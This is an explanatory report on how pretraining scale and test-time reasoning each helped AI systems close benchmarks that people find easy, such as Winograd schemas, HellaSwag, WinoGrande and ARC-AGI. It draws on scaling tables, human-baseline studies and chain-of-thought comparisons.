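# Pretraining Scale and Test-Time Reasoning: What Closed the AI Tests That People Find Easy

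## What makes a test easy for people, and what are the two ways AI comes to pass it?

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Most of the famous ones, such as those covering competition mathematics, graduate science and professional exams, are hard for people too. A smaller group is human-easy, meaning that untrained people score near the top while the AI systems available when the test is published score far lower.

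Two kinds of test that people find easy have the longest record. From 2019 onward, larger pretrained models and further training enabled AI to pass commonsense question sets such as the Winograd schemas and HellaSwag (pick the most plausible ending for a short passage). Scores on the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, barely rose for five years, then climbed when systems began to reason, search or train while answering. Progress therefore seems to have two drivers, which are the size and training developers give a model before anyone uses it and the work the system does after it receives a question.

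### Two sample items

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a better test of understanding than the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives its best-known item: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." The task is to decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Here "it" means the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase.

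The answer flips so that any clue that ignores the changed word, such as which noun comes last or which one is the subject, gives the same answer for both sentences and is therefore wrong for one of them. The test's builders pick one sentence of each pair at random, so such a clue has exactly a 50% chance of being right, the same as guessing. They also tried to exclude pairs that word association could settle. For example, a sentence about a racecar that zooms past a school bus because it is going so "fast" is unsuitable, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in ordinary text. A well-made item requires knowledge that the sentence doesn't supply, such as knowledge about containers and their contents. Readers supply it without noticing that there was anything to resolve.

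In an ARC-AGI puzzle, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output, and must work out the rule that turns one into the other, then apply it to a new input. (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a science question set also called ARC, is unrelated.) The *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the competitions, gives a very small example in which every grid is two cells by two. In the first pair, the input has colour 1 in the top left corner and nothing elsewhere, and the output is all 1s. In the second, the input has colour 4 at the bottom left, and the output is all 4s. The third pair follows the same pattern with colour 6. The test input has colour 8 at the bottom right.

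The answer is a grid full of 8s, and the rule is "fill the grid with the one colour present". But the coloured cell is in the left-hand column in all three examples, so they fit the rule "fill the grid with whatever colour the left column contains" equally well. That rule would leave the test grid blank. Few people would consider it, because they share the puzzle writer's sense of what a natural rule looks like, and this is a large part of why the puzzle is easy for them.

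Real puzzles are bigger but often not much more complicated. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, a 2024 paper on solving ARC by machine, describes one in words and as a short program. The input is a three-by-three grid of black and grey cells. The output is a six-by-six grid in which each black cell becomes a black two-by-two block and each grey cell becomes a two-by-two checkerboard, with blue at the top left and bottom right and red in the other corners.

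The test-taker chooses the height and width of the output and the colour of every cell, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong. With ten colours, even a two-by-two grid has 10,000 possible fillings, compared with two possible answers to the trophy question. The original rules allowed three tries per test input and the current ones allow two, so guessing would almost never work.

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced the puzzles, lists the knowledge they presuppose, which is knowledge of objects that persist and touch, goals, small numbers and elementary geometry. Children typically have all of it before the age of four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). The puzzles require no language or facts about the world. The trophy sentence requires a huge amount of background knowledge and almost no working out. The grid puzzle requires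 very little knowledge, but its rule is new each time and the solver has to find it on the spot.

### What happens before the question

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its output depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Pretraining sets these weights. Developers run enormous quantities of text through the network and, after each batch, adjust the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Pretraining scale means the number of parameters and the amount of data and computation that go into a model before it is tested.

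This could help with the trophy sentence. We can replace "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and compare the probabilities the network gives the two versions. If the training text contained enough sentences about things not fitting into other things, the correct version may well get the higher probability, even though nobody taught the network about containers specifically.

Developers can then use the finished model without changing its weights. In few-shot prompting, they put several solved examples in the input before the real question. ARC puzzles are few-shot by construction, since their demonstration pairs are the solved examples. Developers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of one kind of task, such as thousands of pronoun questions. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but only before the test. A model that then answers without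 writing intermediate steps is answering directly, or "no-CoT".

### What can happen after it

Test-time compute is the computation a system uses to answer a question after receiving it. Its simplest form is the chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. A network does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it produces, so writing more tokens takes more arithmetic. Each step also becomes part of the input for the next, like notes on scratch paper.

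A system can also generate many answers and choose the most common one. This works when the wrong answers differ from one another. If a model gets a grid right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are nearly all different, the right grid easily wins the vote. But voting lowers accuracy on a two-choice question that the model gets right 40% of the time, because all its wrong answers are the same.

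Search with a checker goes further. It suits grid puzzles because a candidate rule, written as a program, can be run on the demonstration inputs and discarded if it doesn't reproduce the demonstration outputs. A pronoun question like the trophy sentence gives a solver no way to check its answer. Passing the check on a grid puzzle doesn't prove a rule right, since the left-column rule above fits all three examples and is still wrong. In 2019 Chollet imagined a solver that would generate candidate programs, keep those that fit, rank them, and submit the best three. A 2024 system built on GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, came close to that outline. It sampled about 8,000 programs, had the model try to correct its own code, and submitted the top three outputs by majority vote, as LeGris, Vong and colleagues describe in *H-ARC* (2024).

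Test-time training differs from other test-time methods because it changes the model's weights. The system expands a puzzle's few demonstration pairs into a larger set, for instance by recolouring or rotating the grids, and fine-tunes the model on that set before answering. Although this is training, it counts as test-time compute because it happens after the question arrives and must be repeated for each new puzzle.

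### Who pays, and how often

That "all over again" is the main economic difference between the two drivers. Let P be the cost of building a model, N the number of questions it will ever answer, and c the cost of computing one answer. The average cost per question is P/N + c. If P were $100 million and N ten billion, the building cost would come to one cent a question, and it would keep shrinking with use. The c term never shrinks that way. (Pretraining scale does leak into it, because a model with more parameters costs more to run for each token.)

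The c term can get very large. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-preview, an early reasoning model, attempted ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in late 2024 at an estimated $200 each in its cheaper setting and $20,000 each in its more expensive one. The hidden test set had 100 puzzles, so the more expensive run cost about $2 million in total. These figures are old, but there is still a large gap between settings. In the 2025 competition report, Chollet and colleagues compare two Google systems on the same puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro solved it with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. Longer reasoning modes write more even when the puzzle doesn't need it, so a token count is a poor guide to how hard the puzzle was.

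### Attributing a gain

Researchers can separate the effects of pretraining scale and test-time compute by varying one, holding everything else fixed, and plotting the scores as a scaling curve. To measure pretraining scale, they give models of several sizes the same questions and the same prompt and have them all answer directly. To measure test-time compute, they keep one model and vary how long it reasons or how many answers it draws. Poetiq provides a fairly clean example of the second approach. It wrote a harness, which is software around a model that prompts it, checks its outputs and retries. The harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Both runs used the same underlying model, so extra pretraining can't account for the difference.

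Few cases show cleanly how much scale or reasoning contributed. A newer model is usually larger than its predecessor, but it has also had different data and different fine-tuning, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of scale. Even with cleaner comparisons, the gain may not divide neatly between scale and reasoning, because each can increase the effect of the other. Suppose a small model scores 10% answering directly and 20% with long reasoning, while a large one scores 15% and 60%. Scale adds 5 points if we compare direct answers and 40 if we compare long reasoning. Of the total rise of 50 points, scale alone gives 5, reasoning alone gives 10, and the other 35 appear only when both are present, so any split of those 35 between the two would be arbitrary.

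This kind of overlap is routine in reasoning models. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding the attempts that reach a right answer), to write long chains of thought before it answers. Developers pay for this training once, before any test question, as they do for pretraining, but its benefit comes mostly through tokens that someone pays for on every question. If such a model beats its plain predecessor, the gain comes from both the extra training and the extra test-time compute, and neither alone would have produced much of it. Running one reasoning model at several reasoning lengths isolates the effect of length but not the effect of the training, because every run uses the same trained model.

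### When a test counts as closed

A test is closed when the best AI score reaches the human baseline or the test's practical ceiling, which may be below 100% if some items are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys. This definition depends on an accurate human baseline. For Winograd schemas, Kocijan and colleagues write that human readers should have accuracy close to 100%, but this is a requirement of the test's design rather than a measurement. Measured human baselines for ARC-AGI differ widely.

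| Puzzles | Who took them | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, private set | Two people | Puzzles solved | 97% and 98% |
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation set | 946 online workers | Average success, first try | 47.8% |
| Same | Same | Average success within three tries | 64.2% |
| Same | Same | Puzzles that at least one person solved | 98.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, all candidate puzzles | 407 paid volunteers | Test grids solved | 62% |
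| ARC-AGI-2, final puzzles | Volunteers from the general public | Test grids solved | 66% |
| Same | Same | Success averaged by puzzle | 75% |
| Same | Same | Puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% |

The online workers in the study by LeGris and colleagues received $10 for a session, normally of five puzzles, with a chance of a $1 bonus. A quarter of those on the evaluation set left before finishing. The average score is 55.9% if their missing answers count as failures and 68.9% if they count as successes. The ARC-AGI-2 volunteers sat in a conference room and earned $115 to $150 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each puzzle solved. Their 100% score is largely a product of selection, because a candidate puzzle went forward only if at least two people had solved at least part of it.

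Judged by the average score of paid online workers, ARC-AGI is only loosely easy for people. It is easy in the sense that nearly every puzzle can be solved by at least one untrained person out of about ten, and motivated individuals can solve nearly all of them. An AI can therefore match the average score and still fall far short of motivated individuals. *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, a 2026 paper, reports 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1 and describes that as closing the gap to average human performance. That score does match the online workers' 60.2% within two tries, but it is more than 35 points below the two people who scored 97% and 98%, though on a different set of puzzles.

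The test conditions matter as much as who takes the test. The online workers saw coloured grids and had an editor with copy and fill tools, and LeGris and colleagues scored them on the first test input only. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the AI systems in the same comparison, received the puzzles as lists of numbers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, asks developers to disclose such differences, along with how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what incentives they had. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, with identical instructions, response format and tools for people and machines, and a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Neither ARC study claims such a sample.

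## How much of the fall of the commonsense question sets was due to scale?

The case for pretraining is strongest on the commonsense question sets. The language models in this section answered without writing a chain of thought, so test-time compute can't explain their gains. That leaves pretraining scale and fine-tuning, and the scores from 2016 to 2023 give a rough estimate of how much each contributed.

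### Winograd schemas

The Winograd Schema Challenge was held as a competition only once, at an AI conference in 2016. Six systems attempted the qualifying round for the schemas, 60 pronoun problems that the organisers had collected from published writing. The best scored 58%. According to Kocijan and colleagues, most of the others used built-in knowledge that covered only the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones.

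BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, didn't help at first. GLUE, a collection of language tests, included a version of the Winograd schemas that year, and systems built on BERT did no better on it than always giving the most common answer. How developers put the question to the model seems to have mattered a good deal. *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations* (2020) lists BERT's scores on closely related versions of the test. A simple classifier on top of BERT got 64%, again no better than always giving the most common answer. A team that kept BERT's word-predicting layer and added Winograd-like training data got 74%. Pretraining had already taught BERT to judge which word fits a gap, and the classifier probably wasted that skill.

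The 72.5% score of May 2019 also came from fine-tuning. *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019) reports that training BERT further on two sets of similar pronoun problems beat the previous best score on the standard 273 sentences by 8.8 points. The same training also improved several other language models.

Reaching 90% took far more practice material. For *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) paid online workers 40 cents for each pair of twin sentences and had three other workers check every question. About 53,000 of 77,000 questions passed. The researchers then removed questions that a machine could answer from surface patterns. They used RoBERTa, Facebook's successor to BERT, to turn each question into a list of numbers. They trained 64 simple classifiers, each on a random sample of 10,000 questions, to guess from those numbers alone which of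 the two options was correct. Among the questions where at least 75% of the guesses were right, they discarded up to 500 of the easiest. They then trained new classifiers and repeated the process until few easy questions remained.

One pair that the filter caught is about a monkey who loved the balls and ignored the blocks because he found them "exciting" (or "dull"). A system could answer by matching the pleasant word with the thing the monkey loved, without knowing anything about monkeys or toys. The filtered set has 12,282 questions, and people score 94.0% on it. The training set also includes the questions that failed the filter, for a total of about 41,000. After fine-tuning on these, RoBERTa scored 79.1% on WinoGrande and 90.1% on the original schemas, where Kocijan and colleagues put human accuracy at around 95%.

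The rise from 72.5% to 90.1% reflects both a better pretrained model and a much larger training set, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model OpenAI published in May 2020, scored 88.3% on the same 273 sentences with no examples and no fine-tuning. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 125 million parameters, scored 66.3%. Pretraining alone therefore came within two points of the fine-tuned record about six months after that record was set. Some of the schemas were in GPT-3's training text, though OpenAI's researchers judged that this had only a small effect on the score.

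### How HellaSwag became hard, and then easy

SWAG, from 2018, gave a caption for one moment of a video and four candidates for the next caption. People scored 88% and the best models at first scored under 60%, but BERT soon passed 86%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced a replacement set and investigated what BERT had learned from SWAG. With the first caption hidden, BERT still scored 74.8%. With the words within each ending also shuffled, it scored 60.4%, when guessing would give 25%. A language model had written the wrong endings, and BERT had mostly learned to recognise that model's style.

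They rebuilt the test by adversarial filtering. A stronger language model, the first GPT, wrote many more wrong endings than the test needed. The researchers trained BERT on a random 80% of the questions to tell real endings from machine-written ones, then tested it on the rest. They replaced the wrong endings that BERT spotted easily with others GPT had written, and repeated this with new random splits until BERT's accuracy stopped falling. Finally, people removed wrong endings that sounded realistic.

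The contexts come from video captions and from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. For WikiHow, the researchers used about three sentences of context and two-sentence endings. At that length, the machine's endings were usually nonsense to people but still fooled BERT. One wrong ending is advice to drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. On the finished set of 70,000 questions, the best model, a fine-tuned BERT-Large, scored 47.3%, while people scored 95.6%.

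Zellers and colleagues also fitted a line to known models' accuracy against their pretraining time. They extrapolated that human-level accuracy would need a billion GPU-hours of pretraining, or more than 100,000 years on one graphics card, unless algorithms improved. According to their leaderboard, RoBERTa scored 85.2% about nine weeks after the first results.

RoBERTa has nearly the same design and size as BERT-Large, at about 355 million parameters, but its developers trained it for longer, on roughly ten times as much text. Most of the 38-point rise therefore came from more pretraining data and computation rather than more parameters. Part of the rise is an artefact, because Zellers and colleagues had chosen wrong endings that fooled BERT, and a model trained differently needn't make BERT's mistakes. They had seen a similar effect when they filtered a WikiHow version of the test against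 the smaller BERT-Base. BERT-Large scored 63% on that version, compared with 45% on the WikiHow questions in the final test.

### Eight sizes of one model

The GPT-3 paper has the most useful scaling curves for these sets, because OpenAI trained eight models of different sizes on the same text and tested them on the same questions. The scores below are the percentage of questions answered correctly, with solved examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. In PIQA, the third set, the model chooses which of two methods would work for an everyday task, such as separating egg yolks.

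| Parameters | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 33.5 | 51.3 | 64.3 |
| 350 million | 43.1 | 52.6 | 69.4 |
| 760 million | 51.3 | 57.5 | 72.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 54.9 | 59.1 | 74.3 |
| 2.7 billion | 62.9 | 62.6 | 75.4 |
| 6.7 billion | 67.3 | 67.4 | 77.8 |
| 13 billion | 71.3 | 70.0 | 79.9 |
| 175 billion | 79.3 | 77.7 | 82.3 |
| Guessing | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| People | 95.6 | 94.0 | over 92 |

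Every score rises with each increase in model size. Over the whole range, a tenfold increase in parameters adds about 15 points on HellaSwag, 8 on WinoGrande and 6 on PIQA. But the last step, from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters, is more than tenfold and adds only 8, 8 and 2 points respectively. The two smallest models score barely above chance on WinoGrande, and the largest is still 16 points below people on both WinoGrande and HellaSwag.

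Adding more parameters to the same kind of model brought little further gain. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Li, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2022) tested Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and five smaller models trained on the same data. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 78.9% on HellaSwag and Gopher 79.1%. Megatron-Turing NLG, which is three times the size of GPT-3, scored 80.2%. It beat GPT-3 by 2.8 points on WinoGrande, but *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a fine-tuned baseline still beat it on the commonsense sets. Extrapolating from their six models, Li and colleagues estimated that a model would need at least 1.4 trillion parameters to match people on HellaSwag, and more than 100 trillion on WinoGrande and PIQA.

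The HellaSwag leaderboard lists a March 2023 score of 95.3% for the base version of GPT-4 (the pretrained model, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions), with ten examples in the prompt. The best prompted score had therefore risen by 15 points, after staying near 80% across a threefold range of parameter counts. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's size or training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from parameters and how much from data, computation or better methods. But pretraining closed HellaSwag without any fine-tuning on it. Both forecasts had assumed that one quantity would grow while the rest of the training recipe stayed the same, but developers kept changing the recipe.

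### Small tuned models against large prompted ones

Long before GPT-4, much smaller models had done better than GPT-3 on some of these sets by training on the task.

| Model | Parameters | How developers used it | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | Prompted with examples | 43.1 | 52.6 | 69.4 |
| RoBERTa | about 355 million | Fine-tuned on each set | 85.2 | 79.1 | 79.4 |
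| GPT-3 | 13 billion | Prompted with examples | 71.3 | 70.0 | 79.9 |
| UNICORN | 11 billion | Trained on six commonsense sets, including these three | 93.9 | 91.3 | 90.1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | Prompted with examples | 79.3 | 77.7 | 82.3 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | Prompted without examples | 79.1 | 71.1 | 80.5 |

Some of these scores are for validation questions and some for test questions, which shifts them slightly, but too little to change the pattern. RoBERTa beat the full GPT-3 on HellaSwag and WinoGrande with about one five-hundredth of the parameters. UNICORN beat Gopher, which is 25 times its size, by 10 to 20 points. On a version of the Winograd schemas in SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, GPT-3 scored 80.1% with 32 examples in the prompt, while Google's smaller T5 scored 94% after fine-tuning.

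The table lets us estimate how much of the rise from the small prompted GPT-3 to UNICORN came from size and how much from fine-tuning. On WinoGrande, the total rise is 39 points. If we enlarge the model first and then fine-tune it, size accounts for 17 points and tuning for 21. If we fine-tune the small model first and then enlarge it, tuning accounts for 27 points and size for 12. Tuning accounts for more than half of the rise in either order. On PIQA, size and tuning each account for about 10 points in either order. On HellaSwag, the split depends heavily on the order. Tuning accounts for between 23 and 42 of the 51 points, and size accounts for the rest.

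These figures are rough because RoBERTa differs from the small GPT-3 in design and pretraining text as well as tuning. But Sakaguchi and colleagues varied the amount of task-specific training directly. The best system scored 59.4% on WinoGrande after training on 800 questions and 79.1% after about 41,000. RoBERTa by itself rose from 68% with a medium-sized training set to 79% with the full one. Its pretraining was the same in both cases, so this gain can only have come from the extra training questions.

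On HellaSwag, fine-tuning helped very little without good pretraining. BERT-Large was fine-tuned on all the HellaSwag training questions and scored 47.3%, only 4 points more than a GPT-3 model of similar size that was not fine-tuned on them. RoBERTa was fine-tuned on the same questions and scored 85.2%. When Zellers and colleagues trained BERT on SWAG and tested it on HellaSwag, it scored 34.6%, so what it learned from one set hardly carried over to a closely related one.

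The effect of scale varied by question set. On HellaSwag, pretraining accounted for most of the gain, since fine-tuning a weak base model failed and GPT-4 did well without it. On WinoGrande, fine-tuning contributed at least as much as size, and every prompted model up to 530 billion parameters scored well below a fine-tuned one with 11 billion. On the original Winograd schemas, large prompted models and fine-tuned models both reached about 90%.

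### What the models were using to answer

A high score on these sets need not come from common sense. Li and colleagues checked for one kind of shortcut. In their main tests, an option's score was the average log-probability of its tokens, and the highest score won:

score(y | x) = (1/n) × Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the question, y is an option and n is the number of tokens in y. Without the division by n, long options would score lower because of their length. For the check, the researchers removed x, so the model had to choose among the options without seeing the question. If a set is sound, this answer-only score should be at chance level.

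Given only the answer options, without the question, Gopher scored 50.8% on WinoGrande, where chance is 50%. It scored 57.0% on HellaSwag, where chance is 25%, and 73.2% on PIQA, where chance is 50%. From the smallest model tested, with 44 million parameters, to Gopher, the ordinary HellaSwag score rose by 51 points and the answer-only score by 31. On PIQA the rises were 18 and 13 points. A good part of the apparent improvement in commonsense with scale therefore reflects a growing ability to pick the right option without reading the question.

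Rejecting a wrong ending without seeing the context can take some idea of how the world works. In one HellaSwag question about shaving, for example, a wrong ending goes from wiping a man's face to another man playing someone else's flute. But this ability is much less than the test was meant to measure. On WinoGrande, the ordinary score rose by 20 points over the same range of model sizes while the answer-only score stayed near chance. That is the best evidence in these sets that larger pretrained models got better at using the sentence.

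HellaSwag also contains typos, ungrammatical sentences, misleading prompts and questions with more than one correct option, and about 68% of model predictions stay the same when testers delete the prompt or replace it with filler text. Some answers may also have leaked into pretraining data, which comes largely from the web, because the right endings in the WikiHow questions are text from a public website. GPT-4's base model scored 98.0% on those questions, above the human 96.5%, but only 90.1% on the video captions, where people scored 94.0%. Memorised articles would produce this pattern. The greater length of the WikiHow endings would too, because they average 41 tokens to the captions' 13 and so give a machine-written ending more room to go wrong. The leaderboard scores don't show how much each of these contributed.

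Scores also depend on how testers run a set. Li and colleagues found that changing the prompt format or the scoring rule could move a model's score by up to 19 points, almost as much as the whole 20-point gain on WinoGrande from 44 million to 280 billion parameters. Comparisons between models from different laboratories are therefore less reliable, since the laboratories may have used different formats. The curves for GPT-3 and Gopher are more reliable because each comes from one team using one procedure.

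The Winograd schemas have similar problems. Although they were carefully written, 37 of the 273 standard sentences can be solved by simple word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and "repaired" is associated more with roofs than with trees. *Back to Square One* (2021) describes a stricter scoring rule that gives credit only if a model gets both sentences of a twin pair right. Under this rule, the score of a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on WinoGrande fell from 89.7% to 79.4% on the original schemas and from 71.5% to 58.5% on the WinoGrande twins.

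Most of the fall on the original schemas comes from requiring the model to get both twins right. A model that is right 89.7% of the time and makes its mistakes independently would do so about 80% of the time. The researchers found stronger evidence of unintended clues by removing the two candidate nouns from the sentences, which should leave nothing to choose between. Chance under pair scoring is 25%, yet the model scored 40.4% on the original schemas and 31.1% on WinoGrande after its filtering. So both sets still contained clues that didn't depend on those nouns, and WinoGrande contained fewer of them.

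In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, that the challenge would attract clever techniques for one narrow kind of ambiguity and leave the problem of understanding untouched. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis, concluded in 2022 that Hofstadter was right and that solving the schemas is no substitute for commonsense reasoning. Their verdict carries some weight because it plays down Kocijan's own achievement, the 72.5% result of May 2019. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) had already reached much the same view. The successful systems had shown that they could resolve pronouns in short passages, but not that they had common sense or any other language skill.

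This verdict is fair about what a score of 90% proves, but it does not show that the models lacked common sense, because a flawed test is weak evidence either way. Craig Boutilier, another early critic, asked the challenge's creators in 2012 whether success would convince them that a system was intelligent, and in the end it didn't. When comparing scale with fine-tuning, the flaws matter mainly because they inflate the apparent effects of both. Larger models exploit surface clues better, and fine-tuning teaches a model which clues a particular set contains.

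### Where the sets stand now

By the definition used here, HellaSwag has been closed since March 2023, when GPT-4 scored 95.3%, 0.3 points below the human figure. That figure comes from majority votes of five online workers on 200 questions from each of the two sources, and 400 questions are too few to settle a difference that small. Some questions also have several correct options, so any further gain would mean little. The leaderboard stopped taking submissions in November 2024, but the research institute Epoch AI still describes the set as a "staple probe of commonsense reasoning" on its *HellaSwag* page.

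UNICORN came within three points of people on WinoGrande. The original Winograd schemas are public, so a new model could score well on them by recalling the answers. Researchers now mostly build variants of these tests. *WinoWhat* (2025) rewords WinoGrande sentences and sorts them by the kind of common sense they involve. It also cites a 2024 project that used language models to write 3,026 new schemas.

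## Does reasoning before answering help on commonsense questions?

The models in the previous section answered directly, so their scores can't show whether a chain of thought would have helped. Testing that requires giving the same model the same questions with and without a chain of thought. For *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that had made this comparison, with 1,218 pairs of scores on 264 datasets. When a paper tried several prompts, they used the best chain-of-thought prompt and the best direct-answer prompt. They left out models fine-tuned to write chains of thought, and methods that sample many answers or call outside tools.

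### Prompted models

Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as tracking whether a coin is heads up after several flips), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories combined, it raised the average from 56.1% to 56.8%. Sprague and colleagues don't count this 0.7-point gain as a success, because a fair comparison would give direct answering the same amount of computation, for instance by combining the answers to several prompts.

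They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. Chain of thought raised the average from 22.6% to 50.2% on the mathematical sets and from 74.8% to 75.7% on the five commonsense sets. Those five included WinoGrande and PIQA, but HellaSwag was not among the 20. The other three were CommonsenseQA, SIQA and StrategyQA. CommonsenseQA has everyday multiple-choice questions, such as where on a river you could fill an upright cup on a sunny day (a waterfall). SIQA is about social situations. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that need several facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

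The table gives averages calculated from the 14 models' individual scores. The last column shows what happened when a bigger Llama 3.1 model answered directly in place of a smaller one.

| Question set | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Change from chain of thought | Change from 8 to 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 79.2 | 77.9 | −1.3 | +9.5 |
| PIQA | 86.4 | 86.4 | 0 | +6.4 |
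| SIQA | 68.2 | 66.9 | −1.3 | +7.4 |
| WinoGrande | 71.8 | 74.1 | +2.3 | +17.9 |
| StrategyQA | 68.7 | 73.0 | +4.3 | +15.2 |

On every commonsense set, using the bigger model helped more than writing out steps, usually by a wide margin. In mathematics, writing out steps helps more. On MATH, a set of competition problems, going from the small Llama to the large one added 9 points, while letting the small one write out its working added 33.

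Most of the small gain in the commonsense average comes from StrategyQA, which was designed to reward breaking a question into steps. The WinoGrande gain is stronger evidence that reasoning helps on commonsense questions. Ten of the 14 models improved, and GPT-4o went from 86.5% to 89.7%, closing about two-fifths of the gap to the human score of 94.0%.

One of their experiments suggests why mathematics is different. The researchers had models turn each word problem into a short program, then compared ways of getting the answer from it. Answering straight from the program gave only a small part of the benefit. Working through it line by line gave much more, and running it in a Python interpreter did better still in most cases. So the written steps help mainly by carrying out a calculation and keeping track of intermediate results, and the waterfall question has nothing to calculate. The same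 division appears in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, where as much as 95% of the gain from chain of thought came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's answer.

### Models trained to reason

These results all come from models prompted to think step by step. Sprague and colleagues suggested that models trained more heavily for chain of thought might do better on other kinds of task, and such models were released soon afterwards. Several of them allow the long reasoning to be turned off, so the same weights can be tested with and without it. The comparisons below use related questions rather than the commonsense sets themselves.

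Theory-of-mind tests ask what a person in a story believes, wants or feels. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three of these tests to two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, with thinking on and off. In the hardest of the three, HiToM, the people in the stories move objects and deceive one another. Its questions nest beliefs up to four deep (a question two deep would be "Where does Anna think Ben thinks the pumpkin is?").

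| Test | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 55.8 | 48.1 | 58.6 | 68.0 |
| ToMATO | 70.5 | 64.8 | 73.2 | 71.4 |
| ToMBench | 67.4 | 72.9 | 75.4 | 77.5 |

Three of the six scores rose, three fell, and the average change is 0.3 points. Individual answers changed more than that average suggests. On the most deeply nested HiToM questions, Qwen3-32B got 58 right in both modes, 49 only with thinking on, and 39 only with it off.

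Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning hurts performance on complex questions of this kind. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on HiToM at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. But they also limited most models' output to 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, about where that limit would cut off a response, so some of them may be unfinished. When Gong and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of thinking and made it answer, its HiToM score rose to 70.6%, higher than in either its thinking or non-thinking mode, which fits both explanations equally well.

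Question format matters too. Without HiToM's multiple-choice options, Qwen3-8B scored 62.9% with thinking on and 51.0% with it off. With the options, thinking lowered its score by about 8 points on the same stories. The researchers think that options lead a reasoning model to look for a justification for each one. Whatever the cause, neither result is much evidence of whether the model can follow who believes what.

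### Recalling facts

On questions about facts, thinking can help a great deal. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested models without web access on SimpleQA and FRAMES. SimpleQA questions each need a single obscure fact, such as who won a particular engineering award in 2010. FRAMES questions often require combining facts, for example to work out which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. The table shows the percentage of all questions answered correctly with thinking off and with a short spell of thinking. For the two GPT-5 models, "off" is a minimal setting that produced no reasoning tokens.

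| Model | SimpleQA, off | SimpleQA, on | FRAMES, off | FRAMES, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 14.6 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 | 22.1 | 22.0 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 22.4 | 16.9 | 32.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 50.4 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 | 3.4 | 8.6 | 18.3 |

GPT-5's 50-point gain on FRAMES overstates how much its recall improved. Its prompt told it to answer only when sure, and it answered 25% of the questions at the minimal setting and 80% after thinking. The gain therefore reflects answering more often as well as being right more often when it answered. GPT-5 mini is a better guide because its prompt had no such instruction. After thinking, it attempted far fewer SimpleQA questions (63% instead of 97%) but still gave more correct answers. Some facts seem to be in the weights but out of reach of a direct answer. This is easiest to understand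 for a question like the Pink Floyd one, where a model that has written "1973" can use the date to look for the album.

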